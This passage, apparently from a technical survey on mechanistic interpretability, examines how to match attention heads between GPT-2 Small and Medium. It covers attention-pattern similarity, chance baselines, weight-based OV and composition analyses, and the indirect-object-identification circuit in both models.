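Stability also fell sharply as prompts got longer. Bali and colleagues tested this with 20 prompts, each cut to lengths from 5 to 50 words. They suggest that longer prompts leave more room for variation in how tokens interact. Some of the drop could also be arithmetic, because short prompts make unrelated heads look more alike. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same for every head. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, a perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token each have $n$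 entries equal to 1, and they share only the entries in the first two rows. Their cosine similarity is therefore $2/n$, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

The optimizer also affected stability. Half of the architectures used Adam, and half used AdamW, a version that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights contribute to instability. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the two GPT-2 Small versions. So the number of heads that match between two models may depend partly on training choices that have little to do with size.

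Finally, Bali and colleagues ablated each head in an anchor model to see how much the model depended on it. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the heads researchers most want to match could be the hardest to find again. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, but its stability was measured with a different similarity score, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

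### Attention to the first token

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. The weights in each row must add up to 1, so a head still has to attend somewhere when no token is relevant. Researchers call the first token an attention sink when heads use it this way.

Sinks can produce false matches. Suppose that one head in Small and one in Medium have these rows for the third token of a text:

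$$a = (0.9,\; 0.1,\; 0), \qquad b = (0.9,\; 0,\; 0.1)$$

Apart from the first token, the head in Small attends only to the previous token, and the head in Medium attends only to the current one. Their cosine is nevertheless almost perfect:

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988$$

Without the first token, the rows become $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, and the cosine is 0.

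The problem is probably common. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Yongzhong Xu counts heads whose strongest tendency is to attend to the first token. They make up 43% of the heads in Pythia 160M, 58% in Pythia 410M, and 78% in OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pythia 410M has as many heads as GPT-2 Medium, but Xu gives no figure for GPT-2 itself.

An easy remedy is to drop the first column of every table before computing the cosine. It is safer not to rescale the rows afterwards, because if a head puts 99.9% of its attention on the first token, rescaling would make the remaining 0.1%, which may be noise, count as much as a row where the head was fully active. Dropping the column also loses some information, since two heads that both shift attention away from the first token only when a name appears are similar in that respect. Reporting the cosine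 with and without the first token would show how much of a match depends on the sink.

### Best matches that arise by chance

Searching more heads raises the best score even if none of them is a real counterpart. Suppose the cosine scores of unrelated heads were independent and followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 12 heads in one layer of Small would then score about 0.66 on average, and the best of Medium's 384 heads would score about 0.80. A researcher who saw only the 0.80 might think it was a good match.

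Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse this problem for comparisons between whole layers. If chance scores vary around a mean $\mu$ with a spread of about $\sigma$, the expected maximum of $M$ comparisons satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{max}] \le \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The square root of the logarithm grows slowly, by about 55% between 12 candidates and 384. Similar candidates also count for less than independent ones, so the inflation among real heads is probably milder than in the invented example. But it does not disappear, and it favors comparisons with larger models.

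Their correction is to find out how high the best score gets when the two models' inputs no longer correspond. For heads, the procedure could go like this:

1. Run both models on many prompts with the same number of tokens. For the chosen head in Small, record the best average cosine among all 384 heads in Medium.
2. Shuffle Medium's prompts, so that each pattern from Small is compared with patterns from Medium on a different text. Use the same shuffle for all 384 heads.
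3. Search all 384 heads again and record the new best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and see how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

If $K$ is the number of shuffles, and $c$ of them reach the real score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+c}{K+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, none of which reaches the real score, $p$ is 0.001. Step 3 must take the maximum again after each shuffle because the search inflates the score, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains for layers. When all 144 heads in Small are tested at a threshold of 0.05, about seven would pass by chance even if no head had a counterpart.

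This baseline can hide good matches between heads that respond mainly to position. A previous-token head attends one position back on every text, so shuffling the texts hardly changes its cosine with another previous-token head, and the match looks no better than chance. Shuffling tests whether two heads respond in the same way to the content of a text. Offset scores are more useful for positional heads.

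Corrected scores also need care when comparing models of different sizes. Gröger and colleagues found that correction mostly removed the apparent convergence of larger models under some similarity measures, though not under one that compares which inputs are near each other. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting a maximum can itself reverse a trend across sizes when the correction depends on the highest chance score among all the layer pairs, which can differ between pairs of models. The correction therefore seems better suited to checking a single match than to ranking pairs of models.

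*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses another baseline, for MLP neurons in five retrained models. It takes each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another retrained model, then subtracts the highest correlation that remains after a random rotation mixes that other model's neurons together. In a retrained model with Medium's architecture, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceed the baseline by more than 0.5. Heads may well be more consistent than neurons, but the result shows that a strict comparison can leave very few matches.

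### Best match or one-to-one match

Bali and colleagues' method can match several heads in one model to the same head in the other. When Zhao and colleagues matched each of the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B with its most similar head in Qwen2-0.5B, a single pattern in the small model was selected more than 1,200 times. The average similarity between two models can therefore be high even when their heads are far from matching one to one.

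The alternative is one-to-one matching, which uses each head at most once and maximises the total similarity. The two methods can give different matches. Suppose Small has heads X and Y, Medium has heads P and Q, and their cosine similarities are as follows.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.93 | 0.40 |

P is the best match for both X and Y. One-to-one matching pairs X with Q and Y with P because that gives a total of 1.83, compared with 1.35 for pairing X with P and Y with Q.

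One-to-one matching is not necessarily better, because it would find a partner for every head in Small, including those with no real counterpart. A stricter option is to accept a pair only if each head is the other's best match. Here that would pair X with P and leave Y and Q unpaired. None of the three methods can detect a head whose work is split among several heads in the other model.

The similarity measure can also change the result. Zhao and colleagues replaced the attention patterns in the second half of Qwen2-72B with their best matches from Qwen2-7B and measured how well the model still predicted text. Log perplexity (lower is better) rose from 2.14 in the original model to 2.41 when they chose matches by cosine similarity and to 5.38 when they used Pearson correlation, so the two measures evidently picked quite different matches.

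### Similar patterns with different effects

Even a match that passes all these tests shows only that the heads attend to the same tokens, not that they write the same output. In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in Small, mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 all attend from "to" to "Mary", but the mover heads raise the score for "Mary" and the negative heads lower it. A head in Medium with the same pattern as 9.9 could therefore be of either type.

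Identifying induction heads poses a similar problem. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on the induction offset but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. They left these heads unexplained and did not count them as induction heads, but a researcher who relied on the offset score alone would have. This is a reason for caution with Medium, which has 24 layers.

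Heads with different attention patterns can also play the same role. In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads give later heads much the same information but attend to different tokens. If Medium relied more on one type and Small on the other, comparing patterns would miss the similarity.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on whether similar patterns are at least interchangeable. They replaced the patterns in eight layers of Qwen2-72B at a time with the small model's and tested the resulting model on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The large model still computed what the heads write at each position. Accuracy was about 57% when they replaced the patterns in the first eight layers, compared with 83% for layers 64 to 71. Cosine similarity was a poor guide to how much harm a replacement did. Apart from the first two layers, patterns in the first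 half of the model were generally more similar to the small model's, yet replacing patterns in the last layers did less harm than replacing them in the most similar layers. Zhao and colleagues think that early errors build up as later layers process them.

### Testing whether heads with the right pattern matter

Xu tested more directly whether a head's attention pattern reveals its role, using Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. In each model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and ablated them together to see whether performance fell. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, usually repeating this with ten random draws.

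The heads selected for the IOI task had the attention patterns of previous-token, induction, mover or inhibition heads. The table gives each model's normal accuracy, then the change in percentage points after Xu removed the heads with each pattern.

| Pattern of the removed heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
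| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models have heads that attend from "to" to the right name, as mover heads do in GPT-2 Small. Removing the top five of these heads lowered accuracy by 18 points in OLMoE, where removing random heads had almost no effect. In OLMo, accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with about 10 for random heads, so the evidence there is weaker. In Pythia, accuracy rose. Xu proposes that earlier heads in Pythia have already computed the answer, so the later heads attend to the right name but aren't needed.

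But whether a head is needed depends on which other heads are missing. When Xu removed Pythia's mover-pattern and inhibition-pattern heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the average logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. Measuring only accuracy can also hide a head's role. Removing the inhibition-pattern heads in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

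Some heads with the right attention pattern reduce accuracy. In another task, the model reads a text such as "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and has to name the right city. Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that seemed most clearly to attend to the right city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five were mainly first-token heads, and their attention to the city was a side effect. Xu then excluded first-token heads and selected five others. Removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

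Excluding first-token heads from the search does not work for every model. In OLMo, all five selected heads were first-token heads, and three of them helped the model when tested one at a time. The heads that replaced them had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating each selected head individually.

Xu also tested the models on comparing years and continuing ordered series, which made 12 combinations of task and model. No two combinations had both the same main type of head and a similar effect from it. Depending on the combination, heads with the expected attention pattern were the main cause of the model's success, a secondary cause, a mere correlate, a hindrance or irrelevant. Only one case of hindrance was clear.

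These results are strong evidence against inferring a head's role from its pattern alone, but weaker evidence about how much Small and Medium differ. Xu's models come from different families, with different architectures and, in Pythia's case, different training data, while the two GPT-2 models share a design and training data. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the variation might come from the random seed.

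Xu's background claim that GPT-2 Small cannot do the IOI task is probably wrong. Xu reports that the model gives the right name only 13% of the time and prefers it to the wrong one in 57% of sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name in 99.3%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also reports a much higher accuracy, 79.7%. These differences are too large to be noise, so Xu probably ran GPT-2 differently. Xu's results for the three larger models don't depend on the GPT-2 Small result, and it is not a reason to doubt that GPT-2 Small has a working IOI circuit to compare with Medium's.

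## Comparing what heads write, from their weights

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium share a vocabulary, so we can describe what a head in either model writes by how attending to each token would change the score of every token. What a head writes depends on its OV circuit, but we can't compare OV circuits directly across the two models because they differ in size and use unrelated coordinates.

### A map from input tokens to output tokens

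The simplest version of this description multiplies the OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, also include the model's first MLP:

$$T_h = W_U\; W_O W_V\; \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The first MLP processes each token's embedding before the head's OV circuit acts on it. The "Monday" column of $T_h$ lists how much head $h$ would add to each token's logit if it gave all its attention to "Monday".

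Gould and colleagues barely explain why they include the MLP, but there are good reasons to. A head in layer 5, for example, never reads a bare embedding, because the first MLP has already added to the residual stream. An MLP works on one position at a time, so including it still gives a map from single tokens to single tokens. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so without the MLP, the same vector would both represent "Monday" as the current token and raise the score of "Monday" as the next token.

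Including the MLP could be misleading if the MLP already computes what is attributed to the head. Gould and colleagues checked this for one type of head, which maps an item in a series to the next, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They read predictions from the residual stream just after the first MLP in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. These predictions were the next item in the series less than 1% of the time. After "Sunday", for instance, the prediction was "morning". So the MLP's output alone was not enough to continue a series.

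The map is still approximate because it leaves out the first layer's attention heads and everything that later layers write before head $h$ reads the stream. Heads in layer 0 act before the first MLP, so their map has to leave that MLP out.

Researchers have tested heads on chosen lists of token pairs. One could instead correlate the full map of a head in Small with that of a head in Medium, but most of the entries are for pairs of tokens that have little to do with each other.

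### Successor heads

Gould and colleagues looked for successor heads, which map an item in an ordered series to the next item. They used eight series: the numbers from 1 to 200, the words from "one" to "twenty", the words from "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and the letters of the alphabet.

To test a head on "Monday", they took the "Monday" column of its map and compared the entries for the seven days. The head passes if "Tuesday" has the highest entry. Its successor score is the proportion of items it passes:

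$$\text{successor score} = \frac{\text{items whose successor has the highest entry in the series}}{\text{items tested}}$$

A head counts as a successor head if it passes the test for more than half of the items. The test ignores tokens outside the series, so a head could pass for "Monday" even if it raised "pizza" more than "Tuesday". Numbers make up 200 of the 294 items, not counting variants such as the same word with and without a leading space, so a head that is good with numbers might pass overall while doing badly on days and months.

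Successor heads appear in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But the evidence within the GPT-2 family is uneven.

| Model | Findings of Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Small | One of the two models where they first found successor heads |
| Medium | Detailed results for a refit from Stanford researchers, not for OpenAI's model |
| Large | No successor head |
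| XL | A successor head, with separate scores for each series |

The result for Large suggests that a type of head found in Small may not be in every larger GPT-2. The cutoff may explain some of this result, since a head that passed on 49% of the items would not count. Large might also continue series using several heads that each do part of the task, which a test of single heads would miss.

Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP and found features that track a number's last digit, such as one that is active for 3, 13 and 23. Passing that feature through the successor head's OV circuit raises the scores of numbers ending in 4. They found the same structure in Pythia-2.8B and the Medium refit without adjusting the autoencoder's settings. This suggests that successor heads in different models produce the same result by the same mechanism,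 but these results do not compare Small with OpenAI's Medium.

Gould and colleagues mainly compare models by the highest successor score of any head in each. This can show that successor heads recur across models, but not which heads match. The case for a match is strongest when each model has only one candidate. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head, 12.0, has eight times the successor score of the runner-up. If Small and Medium each had one head that far ahead, pairing the two would be reasonable, at least for continuing a series.

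Even then, the heads might have other roles. Gould and colleagues measured when head 12.0 helped Pythia-1.4B predict the next token in 128 passages of ordinary text. Continuing a series accounted for only 38% of the improvement. The head also helped complete acronyms, predict later items in a series (such as "third" after "first") and repeat earlier tokens. So another model's successor head could match it on all eight series without helping to complete acronyms.

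### Scoring heads on other relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend this approach to 20 relations between tokens. Examples include copying a name, mapping a country to its capital, and mapping an adjective to its comparative. They call the method MAPS. For a relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of token pairs $(s,t)$, such as (France, Paris), a head's score is

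$$\phi_R(h) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ entries in column } s \text{ of } T_h\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For GPT-2, Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. This test compares the right token with the entire vocabulary, which the successor test does not. To copy the name "Walt", a head must raise "Walt" more than any of the other 50,256 tokens. To find heads that suppress a token, one looks for the lowest entries in the column instead. Testing copy suppression from weights is also based on these lowest entries.

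A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. For GPT-2, that means copying at least 20 of 132 names, or giving the right capital for at least 7 of 43 countries. Random matrices rarely score this high. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the 1,200 OV circuits of GPT-2 XL with random matrices of similar scale, only 5 reached 15% for any relation, compared with 250 of the real heads.

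They also tested whether the scores predict what heads do when the model runs. In GPT-2 XL, removing the 38 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores reduced accuracy at naming capitals from 88% to zero, while removing 38 other heads left it at 86% on average. This is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter, although the test removed a large group of heads at once and doesn't show what any single head does.

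Elhelo and Geva then checked the method against heads already identified in Small and Medium. In Small, it classified all three mover heads of the IOI circuit as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them, but it missed two of the circuit's backup heads. In Medium, it found the mover heads that Jack Merullo and colleagues had described, along with their "capital heads", which map countries to capitals. The Medium comparison excludes five heads that Merullo and colleagues label as mover heads in a diagram without explaining why.

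The same test on weights finds mover heads in both models, which supports the claim that Small and Medium contain this type of head. But the test also picks out many other heads.

### Too many candidates for one match

Besides the known heads, Elhelo and Geva report 25 heads in Small and 46 in Medium that perform similar operations. In Medium, 31 of these copy names and 15 map countries to capitals. For Small, they list only 21 further name-copying heads in their more detailed count, six of which were already known as backup heads. They do not account for the other four of the 25.

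Adding the three mover heads to the 21 gives at least 24 name-copying heads in Small. Medium has 31 besides its known mover heads. Testing for name copying therefore narrows the possible counterparts of Small's head 9.9 from Medium's 384 heads to a few dozen, which helps but doesn't identify a unique match. Each of those candidates also matches the other name-copying heads in Small equally well on this test.

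A stricter threshold would shorten both lists, but there may be no natural cutoff. In the larger models that Elhelo and Geva studied, scores for a given relation varied widely across heads, and no small group scored clearly above the rest. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, the successor head scored far above the next head. GPT-2 XL has 71 name-copying heads by the same criterion, so a single mover head in Small would have even more potential counterparts there.

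Comparing heads on several relations at once could narrow the list. Elhelo and Geva found that the known mover heads in both models also implement other relations. For example, many of those in Medium also map countries to capitals or years to the following year. Here are invented scores for one head in Small and two in Medium.

| Head | Copying a name | Country to capital | Year to following year |
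|---|---|---|---|
| A, in Small | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| P, in Medium | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Q, in Medium | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

P matches A better on names, but Q matches A better overall. GPT-2's vocabulary has enough suitable token pairs for 18 of the 20 relations, and each of those has a suppressing version, so a head's profile could have 36 scores. Elhelo and Geva did not use profiles to pair heads between models. Anyone who did would still need to allow for chance matches, as when comparing attention patterns.

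Profiles would also be of little use for many early heads. Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to find patterns in the tokens most affected by each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. A previous-token head, for example, writes information for later heads to use, and that information need not correspond to any particular next token. Comparing such heads requires looking at which other heads read their output.

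### Which heads can read from which

Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores to measure how well one head's output lines up with what a later head reads. If $W$ is the OV circuit of the earlier head and $R$ is the matrix through which the later head reads, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\;\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The later head can use the earlier head's output in its keys, queries or values, so each pair of heads has three scores. $R$ is the later head's QK circuit $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ for keys, the transpose of that matrix for queries, and the later head's OV circuit for values. If the earlier head writes in a single direction and the later head reads from a single direction, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions.

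Both heads belong to the same model, so their coordinates match, and the result is a single number that can be compared across models after allowing for their widths. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Zhe Wang, 2026) shows that $C^2$ averages $1/d$ for randomly oriented heads, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. A typical chance score is therefore about 0.036 in Small and 0.031 in Medium.

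Richard Wang (not the Wang of the IOI study) computed these scores for every eligible pair of heads in Small, Medium and five other models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that scored at least two standard deviations above chance, then the percentage at least two below.

| How the later head reads | Small | Medium | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through its keys | 55 / 34 | 54 / 28 | 50 / 27 |
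| Through its queries | 61 / 27 | 62 / 20 | 65 / 16 |
| Through its values | 25 / 65 | 25 / 58 | 21 / 63 |

Small and Medium have similar overall percentages, but Pythia 160M, from a different model family, is about as similar to Medium as Small is. The percentages seem to reflect how trained transformers are organized in general, so they give no reason to think that particular heads in Small and Medium match.

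The individual connections are more informative. For Small, Wang drew a graph of the 144 heads, keeping only the 1,051 of 28,512 possible links that were unusually strong for their kind and for the number of layers between the two heads. The previous-token head 4.11 had the strongest link into the keys of every induction head, as expected from the standard account of induction. A clustering algorithm then divided most of the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's top induction heads and two of its three mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9. In ten runs, the algorithm never grouped the third mover head, 10.0, with them.

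Medium's graph also has a community that contains its top five induction heads, with 47 members in total. To see what these communities do, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Wang then replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages. The table shows how much of the improvement this removed.

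| Heads removed | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| The top five induction heads | 60.8% | 4.7% |
| The rest of their community | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| The whole community | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Removing random groups as large as the whole community caused a loss of no more than 3% in either model. Both models therefore have a group of heads, identifiable from weights, that does nearly all of the copying. But Small depends heavily on its top five induction heads, while Medium depends little on its own. This comparison is somewhat unfair because five heads are a smaller share of Medium, where an equal proportion would be about 13. Still, pairing the two top fives would match heads that differ greatly in importance within their own models.

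### The Projection Kernel

A composition score can be high because a few strong directions line up, even if the two heads otherwise have little in common. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that ignores the strength of each direction. A head writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from a subspace of the same size. The Projection Kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap:

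$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later one is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to the directions already chosen. If the subspaces share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. It is 64 for identical subspaces and averages $64^2/d$ for random ones. That average is about 5.3 in Small and 4 in Medium, so raw kernel values are not comparable between the two models either.

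In Small, the strongest links by this measure include several from the IOI circuit, such as the one from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of mover head 9.6. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all the links by each of the two measures and checked how well the top ones picked out the 36 heads with known roles in the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give about 0.25, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The improvement is modest, and some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the inhibition heads, showed up only weakly, so the lack of a strong link in the weights is poor evidence that two heads do not interact.

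Yamagiwa and colleagues got similar results in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, two models from other families, but their experiments give no evidence about Medium. They also found that heads with the same role in one model tend to use overlapping subspaces. We can't use this overlap directly to identify counterparts in another model, because the subspaces of Small's residual stream have no fixed relation to those of Medium's.

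The connections between heads can be compared across the two models. A counterpart in Medium of Small's head 9.9 should copy names and also take its queries from Medium's inhibition heads. The second requirement might rule out many of the 31 additional name-copying heads. Wang's results for Small and Medium compare groups of heads and do not apply this test to individual pairs.

### What a head would write, and when

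These methods describe what a head could do. The map $T_h$ assumes that the head is already attending to a given token, and a composition score shows that a later head could read an earlier one's output, not that it does so on any particular text. Wang also distinguishes potential connections from actual traffic.

Judged by its weights, head 8.11 in Small copies 88% of the names that Elhelo and Geva tested. When they ran the model on prompts such as "This is a document about Donna", the name was the head's top output in only 23% of cases. When the prompt first gave examples of names being repeated, the figure rose to 92%. The head's weights were the same throughout, but the added examples changed where it attended.

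The same problem affects larger groups of heads. In GPT-2 XL, name-copying scores computed from weights correlated at 0.97 with the heads' actual outputs when Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend only to the name. With normal attention, the correlation fell to 0.70. A head in Medium could therefore map names to names almost the same way as head 9.9 in Small, but attend to something else when it processes a sentence about Mary and John.

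## The name-prediction circuit in Small, Medium, Large and XL

The most direct evidence on whether heads in different sizes of GPT-2 play the same roles comes from experiments that intervene on heads while the model does the IOI task. Researchers have done this in all four sizes, but they have studied the larger models much less. They have assigned roles to 26 heads in Small and have a partial list for Medium. For Large and XL, they have little more than a list of heads that act directly on the output.

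### The 26 heads in Small

The three mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in Small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. They also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues tested the heads' OV circuits on names, the name was among each mover head's top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, could steer the mover heads by passing on which name occurs twice (a token signal) or where that name first occurred (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and put the inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into a run on the original sentence. For the sentence about Mary and John, the alterations work like this:

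- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

Combining the alterations gives six conditions. The table shows the average logit difference in each.

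| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Irrelevant | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, irrelevant or inverted token signal. The position signal therefore affects the prediction more than twice as much as the token signal. With both signals inverted, the model predicts "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it normally predicts "Mary" over "John".

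In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the last kind of alteration to look for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of Small's 14 most influential heads. The smallest set that reliably switched the model to the other name was three of the four inhibition heads.

Some of the 26 labels are less certain than others. Wang and colleagues call duplicate-token head 0.10 and induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention is spread more widely. Head 5.8 gives "went" less than a tenth of its attention. Head 0.10 did not stand out on repeated random tokens, unlike the other two duplicate-token heads. A search for counterparts to these heads in Medium would therefore start from loosely defined roles.

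The main heads are easy to find again. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head's output at the last token and found that heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 helped most. This took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. Head 10.7 had a strong effect in the opposite direction. The paper calls it a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative head, although they agree about its effect.

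### Three stages of patching in Medium

Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at Medium. As in Small, only a few heads had much direct effect on the output. But some of these heads attended to neither name, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that their behavior is more complex than that of Small's mover heads.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, went much further. They wanted to compare the IOI circuit with the circuit for a second task, which Small does poorly, so they used Medium and first had to find its IOI circuit. They tested 1,000 sentences, and Medium preferred the right name in every one. They then used path patching in three stages:

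1. They patched the route from each head to the logits and found a large set of mover heads and one negative head, 19.1.
2. They patched the route from each head to the queries of the main mover heads and found three inhibition heads.
3. They patched the route from each head to the values of the inhibition heads and found duplicate-token and induction heads. They checked this last group on repeated random tokens.

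Merullo and colleagues report that all the components of Small's circuit are also active in Medium, but these three stages could identify only five of the seven roles. Wang and colleagues needed two more steps to find the others. They patched the keys of the induction heads at the word after the first "John" to find the previous-token heads, and knocked out the mover heads to find the backup heads. Merullo and colleagues did neither. Medium very probably has previous-token heads, since induction heads usually depend on them, but Merullo and colleagues didn't identify which ones serve this circuit.

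Merullo and colleagues also did not repeat Wang and colleagues' test of ablating everything outside the circuit. In Small, the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance in that test, but there is no comparable figure for Medium. The heads Merullo and colleagues name clearly matter, but others might too.

Merullo and colleagues also name some heads inconsistently. The third inhibition head is 13.13 in the main text but 13.14 in parts of the appendix. The main text lists 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 among the mover heads and describes 18.5 as especially important for IOI. But the list of mover heads for stage 2 omits 18.5 and includes 14.14, which a later count of shared heads seems to exclude from the IOI circuit. These inconsistencies probably make little difference to the conclusions about the circuit as a whole, because Merullo and colleagues tried several subsets of mover heads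 in stage 2 and got much the same result. They matter more for pairing individual heads, since looking for the counterpart of 13.13 would be a mistake if the third inhibition head is really 13.14.

The tests in Small and Medium also differed. In Merullo and colleagues' example, the two sentences differ only in who hands over the gift, so both repeat a name, whereas Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences repeat none. Some differences between the two lists may therefore come from the method.

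### Where the heads are in each model

The table lists the heads named in the two studies, with their relative depths. For Medium, Merullo and colleagues name heads 6.4 and 9.3 as examples from their second task. They say the heads with these roles in that task largely overlap with those for IOI.

| Role | Heads in Small | Relative depth | Heads in Medium | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 0.18–0.36 | Not traced | – |
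| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0–0.27 | 6.4 | 0.26 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.45–0.55 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.3, 9.9 | 0.26–0.39 |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.64–0.73 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 or 13.14 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 0.82–0.91 | 14.14 (uncertain), 15.14, 16.2, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15, 20.6, 20.12 | 0.61–0.87 |
| Negative | 10.7, 11.10 | 0.91–1 | 19.1 | 0.83 |
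| Backup | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 0.82–1 | Not traced | – |

In both models, the main steps start with duplicate-token and induction heads, followed by inhibition heads and then mover heads. But any model that used this algorithm would need roughly this order, so once we know that the models share the algorithm, the shared order adds little evidence that their heads match.

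Relative depth is a poor guide to the inhibition heads. If they kept the same relative depth, Small's layers 7 and 8 would correspond to these layers in Medium:

$$\frac{7}{11}\times 23 \approx 14.6, \qquad \frac{8}{11}\times 23 \approx 16.7$$

Medium's three inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so a search of the 64 heads in layers 14 to 17 would miss them all and find several mover heads instead. Using the same layer numbers as in Small would be even worse, since layer 7 of Medium contains an induction head. Heads with the same full label can also have different roles, as 9.9 is a mover head in Small and an induction head in Medium.

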